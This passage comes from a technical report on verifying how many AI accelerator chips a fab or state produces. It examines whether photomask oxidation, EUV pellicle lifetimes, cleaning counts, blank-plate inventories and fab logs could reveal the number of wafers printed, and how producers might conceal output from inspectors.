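The difference in growth between 6,000 and 10,000 wafers is less than 1 nm in either column. That would be hard to measure reliably, so a fab that declared 6,000 wafers and printed 10,000 would probably get away with it. The difference is much larger between 4,500 and 17,900 wafers, the counts for a state that declares 200,000 accelerators when outsiders suspect 800,000. Whichever formula is right, the growth would be at most 2.6 nm after 4,500 wafers and at least 3.8 nm after 17,900.

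Suppose the inspector measures 5 nm of growth, give or take half a nanometre. The square root gives 14,000 to 21,000 wafers and the straight line gives 21,000 to 26,000. The estimate would be about 20,000 wafers, with an error of roughly a third in either direction, assuming the inspector knows the film and the humidity.

### What could spoil the measurement

Dry air is the biggest problem. Bartlau and colleagues exposed an opaque silicide film to 100 kJ/cm² in dry air, enough for more than 600,000 wafers at 0.15 J/cm² each, and saw no growth. The same exposure in humid air produced a lot of growth. If a fab dried its air enough to halve K and the inspector kept using the old value, the square-root formula would give a quarter of the true number of wafers.

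Dry air also prevents haze, so a fab has good reason to dry its air even if it isn't trying to deceive inspectors. The best-run fabs may therefore have the least physical evidence on their masks. But not every fab had so little evidence on its masks when the studies appeared. Yamazaki and colleagues thought converting every scanner to very dry air would cost too much, and the production masks that Dufaye and colleagues measured had clearly grown. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Study of ArF phase shift masks radiation damage induced scum defect*, still called radiation damage a serious issue for chip manufacturing.

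The growth also depends on the film. Bartlau and colleagues found that attenuated phase-shift film grew about 2.5 times as much as the opaque type. Yamazaki and colleagues changed the composition of the phase-shift film and cut the damage by about 40 percent. Choo, Seo and Lim (2014) suppressed the growth by treating the film with plasma or heating it in a furnace. Hoya, which also makes the blank plates that mask makers write on, has promoted a tantalum-based film as a more durable alternative to silicide. An inspector would need to know which film a mask uses and how the mask maker treated it, and then calibrate against a sample of that film, which the mask maker should be able to supply.

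The inspector also needs to know the original line widths. The measurements on the mask maker's certificate would do if the inspector trusts them. The mask itself may provide a second reference, because some of the plate never receives light. Dufaye and colleagues compared exposed and unexposed areas of the same production mask, but they had to cut it up, which no fab would allow for a mask in use.

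An optical inspection would do less harm. During normal defect inspection, KLA-Tencor's system measures how much light passes through and reflects from each region of the mask, about 100 by 200 micrometres. Subtracting an early map of these measurements from a later one cancels out the circuit pattern and leaves only the change. The inspector would need to see only this difference, which should appeal to a fab that wants to protect its customers' designs.

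The method worked on the test mask but was noisy. After 10 kJ/cm², the spread in transmitted light was 6.7 percent across the exposed die, compared with 2.8 percent across the unexposed die. Printing 10,000 wafers gives a mask about a seventh of that dose, and the resulting change might not stand out from the noise. A longer run would be easier to detect. Dufaye and colleagues recommend that fabs monitor these masks carefully once they have printed more than 50,000 wafers.

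Two other confounders are smaller. Repeated cleaning erodes the pattern and could offset some of the growth. Mask makers might also thicken lines on purpose, since the IBM patent proposes using a laser in moist air to correct features that came out the wrong size. A mask treated this way before delivery would look used when new, unless the inspector took the reference measurement after the treatment.

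### Chips made without EUV

Evidence from 193 nm exposure covers only part of the mask set for TSMC's newest accelerators, but SMIC has no EUV scanners and has to print even its critical layers with DUV light.

In June 2026 SemiAnalysis published its first public teardown from a new laboratory, *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). It examines Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC makes on N+3, a third-generation version of its 7 nm process. The wires in the chip's lowest metal layer have a pitch (the distance from one wire to the next) of 32.5 nm, while the smallest pitch a single DUV exposure can print is about 80 nm.

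SMIC uses self-aligned patterning to make lines closer together than its scanner can print them. The scanner prints widely spaced lines, and the fab coats their sides with a thin film. It then removes the original lines, leaving two narrow walls in place of each. Doing this twice turns each line into four. The lowest metal layer appears to need the quadruple version and the next two layers the double version. The coating and etching steps don't use masks, but the fab usually needs extra masks afterwards to cut the lines to length and block areas that should have no wires. According to the teardown, tighter patterning raises the number of masks and the cost, and makes the layers harder to align.

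Multiple patterning gives the inspector more masks to measure, but it doesn't make any single mask wear faster, because each mask still prints each wafer about once. If 50 of the masks for an accelerator use 193 nm light and silicide film, and random errors make each estimate of the wafer count uncertain by 30 percent, the average of all 50 would be uncertain by only about 4 percent. But the masks share the same scanners and the same air, so averaging wouldn't reduce an error in the assumed humidity or lens losses. Masks for coarser layers that use 248 nm light wouldn't help, because according to the IBM patent, silicide films oxidise only at wavelengths below about 240 nm.

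SMIC is also where inspectors would most want physical evidence, because one government could coordinate all the logs and invoices. A large production run would leave a measurable change. If SMIC printed as many accelerator wafers as TSMC did for Sophgo, using one mask per layer, each mask would have received roughly 8 to 10 kJ/cm², about as much as the test mask had by the end of Dufaye and colleagues' experiment.

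The same run could also push SMIC to replace its masks before inspectors measured them. Dufaye and colleagues found that the growth made little difference to most patterns but narrowed the range of dose and focus that worked for the most delicate ones. A 7 nm design has more delicate patterns than the 40 nm design they tested, and N+3 has less room for error. A careful fab might retire a mask after 5 nm of growth, and inspectors would then need the discarded masks too.

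The teardown also reports that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to the Chinese foundry Hua Hong, at the government's direction. If Hua Hong started making accelerators, its scanners could run at a different humidity and its masks could use a different film. Inspectors would then need a separate calibration for each company, and possibly for each fab.

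## Can EUV masks and pellicles count the wafers printed?

On 193 nm masks, a silicide film oxidises in moist air and thickens the pattern, which gives a rough wafer count. EUV masks use a different film and work in low-pressure hydrogen, which tends to strip oxygen off surfaces, so an inspector would have to measure something else. EUV pellicles wear out quickly, and masks used without them have to be cleaned. Replacing pellicles and cleaning masks both leave records and physical traces that might stand in for a wafer count. This evidence could cover chips from TSMC, Samsung and Intel, but not from SMIC, which has no EUV scanners.

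### A mirror in thin hydrogen

An EUV mask usually has a molybdenum and silicon mirror, a thin ruthenium cap that protects it, and a patterned tantalum-based absorber on top, according to Hayase, Ishida and colleagues in *Boosting blister formation on EUV masks by hydrogen and water vapor*.

*EUV-induced Hydrogen Plasma* (2021) explains that engineers keep about 5 pascals of hydrogen in an EUV scanner, roughly a twenty-thousandth of atmospheric pressure, because activated hydrogen keeps the mirrors clean. They would otherwise run the scanner in a vacuum, since every gas absorbs some EUV light. The light turns some of the hydrogen into a plasma of ions and reactive atoms, which attacks nearby surfaces, including the mask.

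An EUV mask also receives far more light energy than a 193 nm mask, because the mirrors between the mask and the wafer absorb most of the light the mask reflects. Stortelder, Ebeling and colleagues tested mask materials at the Dutch research organisation TNO. Their paper, *First results of EUV-scanner compatibility tests* (2021), equates a peak dose of 960 kJ/cm² with at least 150,000 wafers, assuming a 300-watt light source and a resist that needs 30 mJ/cm². That is up to 6.4 J/cm² per wafer, about forty times the 0.15 J/cm² estimated for a 193 nm mask. The earlier example of 10,000 accelerator wafers would give each EUV mask up to 64 kJ/cm².

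EUV light crosses the pellicle twice, so a pellicle that transmits 88 percent in a single pass, the best on sale in 2021, blocks about 23 percent of the scanner's light. A pellicle that transmits 90.6 percent blocks about 18 percent. TSMC gives this loss of light as its reason for running EUV masks without pellicles.

### Does a pellicle point to large dies?

Shilov (2021) writes in *EUV Pellicles Ready For Fabs, Expected to Boost Chip Yields and Sizes* that the damage from a particle on a bare mask depends on how many dies share the mask. If there are 25, one particle spoils 4 percent of the output. If a single die fills the mask, as the H100's does, one particle can spoil every die on every wafer until somebody notices. TSMC and Samsung had found ways to print smaller chips without pellicles, but Shilov considered pellicles critical for large dies.

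Fabs' past practice doesn't support treating a pellicle on an EUV mask, or a bulk order for EUV pellicles, as a sign of accelerator production. Chen (2025), in *EUV Lithography Without Pellicles*, cites reports that EUV users generally do without pellicles, and a 2023 paper in which TSMC reported that it had only just completed its pellicle facilities and was not yet using them in production. The H100, which has one die per mask, dates from 2022, so TSMC presumably printed the first H100s using EUV masks without pellicles.

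By a rough calculation, a fab could tolerate some particles on its EUV masks. According to Chen, in *Mask Contamination*, the scanner manufacturer ASML aimed for one added particle every 10,000 wafers, and a fab might have to inspect one wafer in every 100 or so. If the particle lands at a random moment, the fab prints about 50 bad wafers before the next inspection, or 0.5 percent of the 10,000. Over 20 EUV layers, that would add up to about 10 percent of wafers. This is expensive, but a fab that catches the defect before etching can strip the resist and print the wafer again. An accelerator die also has spare processing blocks, so a particle that hits one block needn't ruin the die.

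Pellicles may yet become normal for large dies, since TSMC has claimed big improvements in its own. A pellicle would still be weak evidence that a mask prints large dies, because pellicles raise the yield of small dies too. Anyone close enough to a mask to see its pellicle could also count its dies, from the plate itself or the scanner's job file. Inferring die size from pellicles would be useful only to someone who had a pellicle supplier's sales figures and nothing from the fab.

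### How long a pellicle lasts

Published lifetimes for EUV pellicles differ by more than a factor of ten. Chen reports two results that the Korean supplier S&S Tech published in 2025. The transmission of a metal-silicide pellicle fell from 92 to 90 percent after four hours under a 400-watt source, and the pellicle ruptured after five hours. A carbon-nanotube pellicle lasted 13 hours in a scanner environment, but only with a special surface treatment and coating.

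Both figures are in hours, but an inspector needs a wafer count. *How carbon nanotubes can transform the semiconductor industry*, an article by Canatu, which makes nanotube membranes, gives an output of 160 wafers an hour for a 400-watt source. At that rate, five hours would be about 800 wafers and 13 hours about 2,100.

*Multilayered EUV pellicle* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) says it is challenging to keep a thin film stable over 5,000 wafer exposures with more than 90 percent transmission, which suggests a target lifetime of about 5,000 wafers. Chen also cites an analyst's report that TSMC was reluctant to use pellicles because it would have to replace them every three to four days, at over $10,000 each. At 1,500 wafers a day, his figure for a scanner's output, each pellicle would last for 4,500 to 6,000 wafers.

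TSMC has published only ratios for its own pellicles. *TSMC Outlines Path to EUV Success* (Shilov, 2024) reports the company's 2024 claim that they lasted four times as long as commercial ones and had 4.5 times the output. TSMC didn't say which commercial product it used for comparison or how long that product lasted, so the table multiplies the lowest and highest figures for other pellicles by 4.5.

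| Pellicle | Lifetime as published | Wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Metal silicide, 2025 test | 5 hours, to rupture | 800 |
| Carbon nanotube, 2025 test | 13 hours | 2,100 |
| Research target | 5,000 wafers | 5,000 |
| Reported replacement interval at TSMC | 3 to 4 days | 4,500 to 6,000 |
| TSMC's own, 2024 claim | 4.5 times commercial output | 3,600 to 27,000 |

Some of the spread comes from the materials. Purwar, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Development and performance of high-power EUV pellicles for HVM*, say a pellicle for a 600-watt source has to withstand both the power and the hydrogen radicals. Heat is a severe problem for solid films. ASML's product manager for pellicles told an interviewer that at 400 watts a pellicle reaches 600°C, which the earlier polysilicon version couldn't survive. Nanotubes let more light through, but hydrogen radicals attack them, and Chen reports damage after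 only three hours of exposure.

The figures also measure different things. Five hours is the time to rupture, 5,000 wafers is a goal that includes a minimum transmission, and three to four days is a maintenance interval, which includes time when the scanner isn't printing. At 160 wafers an hour, 4,500 to 6,000 wafers take 28 to 38 hours of exposure. That is still more than five times the silicide result, which may mean that the laboratory test was harsher than a scanner or that the fab was using a better film. One hour of testing can also equal many hours in a scanner. At TNO, Stortelder and colleagues fitted the equivalent of 150,000 wafers into six hours by concentrating the light on one spot.

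TSMC's two ratios are consistent if both compare its pellicles with the same commercial product. TSMC would then print about 12 percent more wafers per day of each pellicle's life, perhaps because its pellicles let more light through. But TSMC had a commercial reason to choose a flattering comparison.

Opinions about nanotube pellicles have varied, as have the numbers. Philipsen, Thakare and colleagues reported in *EUV masks*, a 2021 set of slides from the Belgian research centre imec, that uncoated nanotube pellicles did not yet meet the lifetime specification. Timmermans, Brems and Gallagher (2024), also of imec, said the durability of its nanotube membrane was compatible with planned increases in scanner power. Kang and colleagues (2024) wrote that nanotubes still had problems with hydrogen.

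### Counting pellicles

If an inspector finds four used pellicles from one mask but does not know their type, the pellicles could represent 3,200 wafers at 800 each or 108,000 at 27,000 each. The inspector would need the fab's own replacement interval to get a useful wafer estimate from the pellicle count.

Knowing how often the fab changes pellicles makes the estimate much more precise. If it really changes them every 5,000 wafers, then four used pellicles plus the one on the mask mean that the mask has printed between 20,000 and 25,000 wafers, or 22,500 give or take 11 percent. But the interval needs a reliable source, because a fab that wanted to hide half its output could claim to change pellicles every 2,500 wafers.

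An honest fab might change its pellicles well before they were likely to fail. According to DigiTimes' *South Korea developed EUV pellicle with 90% transmittance*, Samsung worried that a pellicle would break inside the scanner, which could halt production for days or longer. For such a cautious fab, an inspector who multiplied the number of pellicles by their tested lifetime would overestimate the number of wafers printed.

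The used pellicles might settle the matter. The silicide film lost about half a percentage point of transmission per hour, so a laboratory that could measure transmission to a tenth of a point could in principle tell how long a film had been in use to within about 12 minutes, or some 30 wafers. The laboratory would need to know the starting transmission and assume that the loss was steady, which a single pair of readings can't establish. Purwar and colleagues also measured how a pellicle's composition changed after EUV exposure, by firing ions at the film and analysing the ones that bounced back. If the supplier kept a sample of each batch, a laboratory could expose it to known doses and compare the results with the used films.

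As at 193 nm, this would work only if the fab kept its old pellicles for the inspectors. They could check for missing pellicles against purchases from outside suppliers, but Tom's Hardware's *How TSMC managed to increase efficiency of ASML's EUV tools* reports that TSMC plans to convert an old fab to make its own.

### Counting cleans

Particles accumulate on a bare mask and the fab cleans them off, so the number of cleans should rise with the number of wafers printed. ASML's target is one added particle per 10,000 wafers, or about a week of printing. In a 2025 study that Chen cites, the memory manufacturer Micron assumed one per 20,000. SK hynix, another memory manufacturer, had earlier reported rates as high as one a day, or roughly one per 1,500 wafers.

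An inspector can add up particles across many masks, because particles presumably land more or less at random. Adding up haze events may not help, since haze seems to appear only after a threshold dose. If 20 of an accelerator's masks use EUV light and each prints 10,000 wafers, the fab would expect to clean the set about 20 times at ASML's rate, assuming one clean for each particle. For random events, the uncertainty in a total of N is about √N, which here is about 4.5 cleans, or 22 percent. A single mask would be much less informative, because it would have a 37 percent chance of needing no clean.

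Uncertainty about the particle rate matters far more. The same 20 cleans imply 1,500 wafers at SK hynix's rate, 10,000 at ASML's and 20,000 at Micron's. The rate can also change within one company. TSMC says it cut the number of particles falling on its masks from hundreds per 10,000 wafers to single digits by 2020. An inspector who calibrated the method on TSMC's early EUV production and applied it a few years later would have greatly underestimated output.

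A dishonest producer could exploit this by claiming a higher particle rate than it really had. The state in the earlier example declares enough accelerators to fill 4,500 wafers, but outsiders suspect 17,900. If it really printed 17,900 and each mask picked up an average of one particle per 20,000 wafers, it would have cleaned its 20 EUV masks about 18 times in all. To attribute those 18 cleans to only 4,500 wafers, it would have to claim one particle per 5,000 wafers, or two per 10,000. That is well within TSMC's "single digits" per 10,000, so the claim would be hard to refute.

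Even accurate cleaning records would be hard to convert into a wafer count. One clean may remove several particles, and a fab may ignore a particle that landed where it does no harm, or clean on a fixed schedule. Masks also pick up dirt when workers or robots load them into a scanner, so a mask that a fab moves between scanners every day may need more cleaning than one that stays in place. Masks with pellicles still need cleaning, and might need it more often. Chen cites Samsung research suggesting that the pellicle hinders the hydrogen that would otherwise clear contaminants from the mask's surface.

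### Does cleaning leave a mark?

If cleaning damages a mask measurably, an inspector could check the number of cleans without trusting the maintenance log. The evidence is mixed. Micron found that even one clean changed the line widths and edge profile on masks with a newer type of absorber called low-n. After ten cleans, some of the more delicate patterns printed well over a noticeably narrower range of focus and dose. Samsung reported in 2015 that a standard mixture of sulfuric acid and hydrogen peroxide could alter the absorber's line widths after as few as ten cleans.

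Older tests were more reassuring to mask owners. In *22X mask cleaning effects on EUV lithography process and lifetime*, George, Chen and colleagues cleaned one mask 22 times with the same kind of acid mixture and found no significant difference between its printing and that of a matching uncleaned mask. But their line-width measurements were uncertain by about 2 nm, and the finest lines they printed were 36 nm wide, so they could have missed changes that matter on a current mask.

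The cleaning-equipment company SUSS has published even better results. *Extending the Ruthenium Capping Layer Life Time of Extreme Ultra-Violet Lithography Photomasks* reports no change in line width over 50 cleans and an average change in reflectivity of 0.04 percent per clean over about 70 cleans. At that rate, ten cleans would change reflectivity by only 0.4 percent. In another paper, *Ruthenium Capping Layer Preservation for 100X Clean Through pH Driven Effects*, SUSS expected a mask without a pellicle to withstand up to 100 cleans.

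The damage therefore depends on the chemicals, the absorber and how fine the pattern is, so an inspector would need a separate calibration for each combination. Each calibration would also have to cover wear that isn't visible from above. TSMC found that oxygen from cleaning can pass through the ruthenium cap and form silicon dioxide beneath it, eventually making the cap peel.

At one clean per 20,000 wafers, even a perfect count of cleans would give only a rough count of wafers. Chen calculates that a mask that lasts only ten cleans, or 200,000 wafers at that rate, would need replacing about twice a year, which is unheard of for DUV masks. But 200,000 wafers is three or four times as many as TSMC apparently used for Sophgo's entire order. A mask printing a normal run of accelerators might have been cleaned once or not at all.

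TSMC may also have stopped making the marks. It says that in January 2020 it put a dry technique into automatic use in all its 300 mm fabs, which removes particles without the usual water and chemicals and has lengthened the life of its masks. If so, the chemical damage that Micron and Samsung measured might not appear at TSMC, which prints most of the world's accelerators.

### Oxide, carbon and the date of last use

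EUV light changes the mask's surface. In *Study of EUV reticle storage effects through exposure on EBL2 and NXE*, Jonckheere, Wu and colleagues (2020) used TNO's test machine to give a mask the equivalent of 10,000 wafers' exposure in less than a day. The exposure removed carbon from the surface and turned ruthenium oxide back into ruthenium. When they stored the mask in air, the carbon and the oxide returned and kept building up for more than a month.

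An inspector can't count wafers from a change that reverses itself, and this change also seems to reach its limit early. In one test by Stortelder and colleagues, an instrument detected a faint imprint of the light spot after two minutes, equivalent to about 800 wafers. The imprint was fading by eight minutes, or about 3,300 wafers. The researchers saw no further change in the spot for the rest of the six-hour test, so a mask that had printed 10,000 wafers would look much like one that had printed 100,000.

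But the return of the oxide might help to date a mask's last use. If a mask is logged as having sat in a storage cabinet for two months, but its surface has hardly any carbon or oxide, the inspector has a reason to ask whether the fab used it recently. The fab could answer that it had stored the mask in a vacuum. Philipsen and colleagues show that masks kept in the scanner's vacuum library avoid the effect.

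Storage also leaves a small trace on the wafers. After a mask has been in air, the printed line width drifts slightly over the first wafers of a batch as the light cleans the mask. A fab that measures line widths on those wafers would therefore have an indirect record of how often it took the mask out of storage. A fake log would have to agree with those measurements, and few people faking one would think of that.

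Comparing exposed and unexposed areas works on 193 nm masks but would be less reliable on EUV masks. Jonckheere and colleagues found the same cleaning effects centimetres away from the exposed spot, because the hydrogen plasma spreads beyond the light. After several weeks of storage in air, they could still detect a local difference in EUV reflectivity. That difference could help count wafers only if it grew steadily with dose, which they don't claim.

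### Blisters and trapped hydrogen

Hydrogen can get under the mask's surface layers, collect there as gas and push the layers up into blisters. Blisters are permanent, so in principle they could record heavy use. Hayase and colleagues measured the EUV dose at which the first blister appeared on fragments of masks and of blank plates. The table converts some of these doses to minimum wafer counts, at 6.4 J/cm² per wafer.

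| Fragment | Hydrogen pressure (Pa) | Water vapour added | Dose at first blister (kJ/cm²) | Wafers, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank with deliberately weak adhesion | 70 | No | 230 | 36,000 |
| Same type | 5 | No | None in 8 hours (about 1,030) | 160,000 |
| Same type | 5 | Yes | 622 | 97,000 |
| Standard blank | 70 | Yes | None by 986 | 154,000 |
| Finished mask from another maker | 5 | No | 179 | 28,000 |
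| Same type | 5 | Yes | 109 | 17,000 |

The intensity and time listed for the last fragment multiply to about 136 kJ/cm², so its figure may be nearer 21,000 wafers. Either way, the threshold varies at least sevenfold with how the maker built the mask and how much water vapour was in the chamber, even though the vapour pressure was only about a thousandth of a pascal. An inspector would need to know how dry a scanner had been over its whole history to interpret a blister.

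Stortelder and colleagues exposed four newer absorber materials to hydrogen plasma equivalent to at least 250,000 wafers. They found only a few isolated blisters, which they attributed to particles or flaws in the coating rather than to the materials themselves. A blister can therefore appear early because of a particle, or not at all. None of the fragments in the table blistered at 64 kJ/cm², the most that the earlier 10,000-wafer run would deliver. A fab would also discard a mask with a blister in its pattern, so the inspector would see only masks without such blisters.

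The hydrogen inside the mask may be more promising. Hayase and colleagues found more of it after exposure, from the surface down to the mirror layers. It is the closest equivalent on an EUV mask to the isotopes that Fetter proposed to measure in reactor graphite, but hydrogen can diffuse out of a mask in storage, while those isotopes stay in place. Nobody seems to have published a curve of hydrogen content against wafers printed. Finding out whether such a relationship exists would take a series of exposures at different doses, with measurements repeated after weeks of storage.

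In *Actualizing EUV mask model during a reticle's life through TEM/EDX analysis* (2025), Jonckheere, Richard and colleagues at imec used an electron microscope and X-rays to identify the elements in each layer of a mask, so that engineers could update the computer model of the mask over its life. This kind of analysis should show oxide growth, a thinning cap or a changed absorber edge in one image. It normally requires cutting a thin slice from the plate, however, so an inspector could use it only on masks that a fab had retired. It was also meant to improve simulations of printing, and turning it into a wafer count would require calibrating it against masks with trustworthy logs. Fabs have such masks, and collecting a few dozen with known histories from several fabs would be the obvious way to test whether any EUV trace accumulates with the number of wafers printed.

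### High-NA machines and larger masks

High-NA scanners will change the count again because their field is half the size. Printing one layer of an H100-sized die can take two exposures joined together, using two masks that each carry half the pattern. Philipsen and colleagues call this in-die stitching. The two images have to meet without spilling light into each other, so the designer has to keep critical patterns out of a band around the join.

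An inspector should expect masks that are stitched together to have equal counts, as with the two masks of a split layer, and should not add the counts together. Stitching would be much better evidence of a large die than a pellicle is, because a designer would be unlikely to accept the extra masks and the stitching band for a die that fitted within 429 square millimetres. A large die could still belong to a graphics card or a server processor.

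For smaller dies, a single half-field mask still prints the whole layer, but the scanner needs about 160 exposures to cover a wafer instead of 80. Dividing the exposure count by 80 would double the wafer count. According to EUV Litho's *2025 EUVL and Source Workshop Abstracts* (2025), faster stages and stronger light sources have offset the effect of the extra exposures on the scanner's speed. Stronger sources also heat pellicles more, so pellicle lifetimes an inspector had established on older scanners wouldn't apply.

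In September 2026, TSMC (2026) and ASML announced a joint effort to replace today's 6-inch masks with 12-inch ones for high-NA machines, partly to remove the constraints of stitching. These machines shrink the pattern by a factor of four in one direction and eight in the other, so a full field of 26 by 33 mm takes up 104 by 264 mm on the mask. That fits on a 12-inch plate (about 305 mm across) but not on a 6-inch one (about 152 mm).

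The plan calls for a pilot line for the larger masks by 2031 and full lithography systems ready for production by 2033. TSMC intends to start high-volume production with high-NA machines in 2030, using 6-inch masks. For at least three years, TSMC could therefore be printing some layers of large dies with pairs of masks, unless designers switch to smaller dies or keep those layers on standard EUV scanners. When the 12-inch masks arrive, each of those layers would need one mask instead of two, with no change in output. An inspector comparing mask orders from before and after the switch would have to account for this drop.

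## Could a producer hide masks or misstate their use?

Physical wear gives a rough wafer count at best, and only for the masks that inspectors get to examine. A producer could conceal output by deleting log entries, putting false labels on masks, scrapping worn masks before anyone measured them, or printing the hidden wafers with undeclared masks. The first three happen inside the fab, but undeclared masks require blank plates and a mask shop, so outsiders are more likely to hold evidence of them.

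### Deleting, relabelling and scrapping

The easiest way to hide production is to print extra wafers with declared masks and delete the log entries afterwards. The producer would have to delete entries for every mask in the set, and the masks would keep any wear the hidden wafers caused. *Fab Forensics* (Bloom, Narahari and Simha, 2010) describes a log that would reveal deletions, intended to help fab owners catch employees who tampered with customers' design files. Each workstation that edits the files would contain a trusted platform module, a security chip that signs data with a secret key. When someone saves a change, the module combines it with the fingerprint of everything before it, computes a new fingerprint and signs the result. The designer gets a copy each time. If anyone later removed an old entry, none of the fingerprints after it would match.

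A similar chip in a scanner could sign a record of every wafer and mask. But Bloom and colleagues assume that the attacker can't open the computers and that the fab owner is honest, because owners have legal and financial obligations to be. A government hiding accelerators could give the owner orders and open any machine. It could also disconnect the chip for a night, so inspectors would need to check the signed log against separate evidence, such as the number of wafers on the line.

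A fab could also register a whole set of accelerator masks as a phone processor. It wouldn't have to delete anything, and the log would be complete and consistent but name the wrong product. As with mislabelled wafers, this is practical mainly for accelerators built from small dies. The fab would still need a phone company willing to claim the wafers, and a real one would have its own invoices that could be checked. A state that controlled both companies could arrange the false claim.

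Destroying worn masks is harder to identify as cheating, because fabs routinely scrap masks. An agreement could require fabs to keep every retired plate, and storage would not be a problem. A standard plate is 6 inches square and a quarter of an inch thick, so two copies of an 89-mask set would fill about 26 litres without their protective pods. But each plate carries a customer's circuit, and the customer may want it destroyed. If a plate went missing, inspectors would have only that mask's log to check.

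### Who could make an undeclared set

An undeclared mask set avoids most of these problems, because the declared masks and their log would show nothing wrong. One copy of each mask would be enough for a modest run, since a scanner that prints 200 wafers an hour can print 10,000 in 50 hours.

TSMC, Samsung and Intel make their most advanced masks in their own shops. Such captive shops had 64 percent of the mask market in 2018, according to the SEMI figures given earlier, and the newest techniques favour them. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Expert Panel Sees History Of Continuous Photomask Innovations*, a panellist says the curved mask shapes used for advanced chips require close communication between those who compute the pattern, those who print with it and those who make the mask. Such communication is easier inside one company.

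Tekscend, formerly Toppan Photomask, is the largest merchant mask maker, with 37.8 percent of the merchant market in 2024 according to the company-profile site Envalith. If merchants still had 36 percent of the whole mask market, as they did in 2018, Tekscend's share of the whole would be about 14 percent. Tekscend makes some EUV masks but is still preparing to mass-produce them in Japan. Evertiq's *Toppan and IBM to advance development of EUV photomasks* reports that the two companies agreed to develop masks for 2 nm chips together for five years from early 2024.

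Today, outside mask makers may not have a copy of the mask order for an EUV accelerator. That could change slightly, because Envalith expects memory manufacturers that make their own masks to outsource more of them as AI demand grows, and Photronics has installed a multi-beam writer, the type of machine used for the most advanced patterns. Photronics also says it goes through a qualification process with each customer before becoming an approved supplier. A fab therefore couldn't quickly switch to a mask maker that inspectors weren't watching, and the test plates and correspondence from qualification would be further evidence of the switch.

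### What an undeclared set would use up

Even a captive mask shop usually buys its blanks. Two Japanese companies, Hoya and AGC, make nearly all the EUV blanks, which are hard to make because the mirror has to be almost free of defects. An inspector who can't trust a mask shop might therefore count the blanks delivered to it.

The number of blanks needed for one mask set depends on how many masks the shop spoils. The eBeam Initiative (2018), an industry group that surveys mask makers, reported yields of nearly 94 percent for all masks and 72 percent for EUV masks in the year to June 2018. EUV yields have probably improved since then. Suppose an accelerator needs 89 masks, 20 of them EUV. At the 2018 yields, the shop would use about 28 EUV blanks and 73 others.

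Those numbers are tiny next to the industry's output. Ten mask makers reported making about 559,000 masks in the year to June 2020, so a hidden set would add one mask in every 6,300. EUV masks are a small part of that total, but a hidden set would still be hard to see in one large shop's figures. A shop that used 5,000 EUV blanks a year and got 3,600 good masks would have a yield of 72 percent. If it made 20 of those masks secretly, it would declare 3,580 and a yield of 71.6 percent.

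Inspectors could do much better by accounting for each plate separately. The blank maker would list the identity of every plate it shipped, and the mask shop would have to show where each one was, including the spoiled ones. The 28 blanks would then be specific, identifiable plates that were missing. EUV blanks are unusually suitable for this because blank makers map the defects buried in each mirror, and mask makers use the map to position the circuit so that the absorber covers them. An outside company could hold the map and use it to identify the plate, since a producer could grind off and replace an engraved number but couldn't move the defects.

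The shop would also need time on a writing machine. Mask makers reported that multi-beam writers took about 12 hours a mask on average in 2020. At that speed, 28 EUV plates would take one machine two weeks. Two weeks is too little to show up in a large shop's annual total, but the machine's manufacturer services it and might have usage logs that the shop doesn't control.

Another weakness of blanks as evidence is that the number needed doesn't grow with output. One mask set can print 10,000 wafers or 50,000. Pellicles wear out, so a bigger hidden run uses more of them. AEI, a Japanese electronics trade publication, reported in June 2024 that Mitsui Chemicals planned to make 5,000 carbon-nanotube pellicles a year at its Iwakuni-Ohtake works and to finish building the plant by December 2025. Mitsui has made silicon-based EUV pellicles commercially since 2021, under licence from ASML. The table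 compares a hidden run's pellicle use with the planned nanotube output. It assumes that each of the 20 EUV masks has a pellicle, a pellicle lasts 5,000 wafers, and 70 percent of the 64 dies on each wafer work.

| Hidden wafers | Working dies | EUV blanks | Other blanks | EUV pellicles | Share of Mitsui's planned output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 448,000 | 28 | 73 | 40 | 0.8% |
| 25,000 | 1,120,000 | 28 | 73 | 100 | 2% |
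| 50,000 | 2,240,000 | 28 | 73 | 200 | 4% |

If a pellicle lasted only the 2,100 wafers of the nanotube test described earlier, 10,000 wafers would take 100 pellicles, or 2 percent of the planned output. Even an order for 4 percent would be hard to notice, unless the customer had no declared reason to buy pellicles. TSMC also makes its own pellicles, and a fab could avoid buying any by printing without them and accepting more defects. Pellicle sales are therefore a weak check on TSMC, and they wouldn't expose a producer that cheated carefully.

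Outside companies do some of the maintenance on older kinds of mask. Compugraphics' *Pellicle Replacement* describes a service in which the mask maker removes a damaged or aged pellicle, cleans the mask, fits a new pellicle and inspects the result, on the same day if necessary. The fab would not control such a company's records, but a fab hiding a mask would presumably do the work itself.

### China's mask makers

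The same estimate comes out differently for China, because SMIC needs only DUV blanks. SMIC has its own mask shop, while Newway, Qingyi and foreign companies with plants in China sell masks to others. Photronics has two of its eleven plants in China and a joint venture with Dai Nippon Printing in Xiamen. A government that wanted secret masks would use SMIC's shop, where no outsider sees the orders, rather than a company that files annual reports in the US.

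If an accelerator on SMIC's 7 nm process needs 100 DUV masks, making them at a 94 percent yield takes about 106 blanks. Mask makers all over the world use DUV blanks for ordinary chips, so 106 more would not be noticeable in world sales, though they would be more noticeable in deliveries to one mask shop. If SMIC made 3,000 advanced masks a year, a hidden set would raise its use of advanced blanks by about 3 percent. To account for the extra blanks, SMIC would have to report a yield of about 91 percent instead of 94.

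Japanese companies, chiefly Hoya and Shin-Etsu, are also major suppliers of advanced DUV blanks. If Japan joined the agreement, the suppliers' delivery lists would show how many plates SMIC's mask shop had received, and inspectors could ask to see each one. This is probably the best outside evidence available for a Chinese set, but it would become less useful if SMIC bought a few hundred extra blanks before the agreement began, or bought from Chinese companies that are developing their own. Inspectors would need an inventory of blanks on the agreement's first day, including those in warehouses that the mask shop doesn't own.

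### Marks that print on the chip

Suppliers' records can suggest that an undeclared mask exists, but to show that it printed a particular wafer, inspectors would need some sign on the wafer itself. In the IBM patent *Secure fingerprinting of a trusted photomask*, Karve, Muthinti and colleagues (2024) propose hiding such a sign in the mask. They were addressing a different problem, in which a customer sends masks to a fab it doesn't trust and wants to know that the fab used them rather than altered substitutes.

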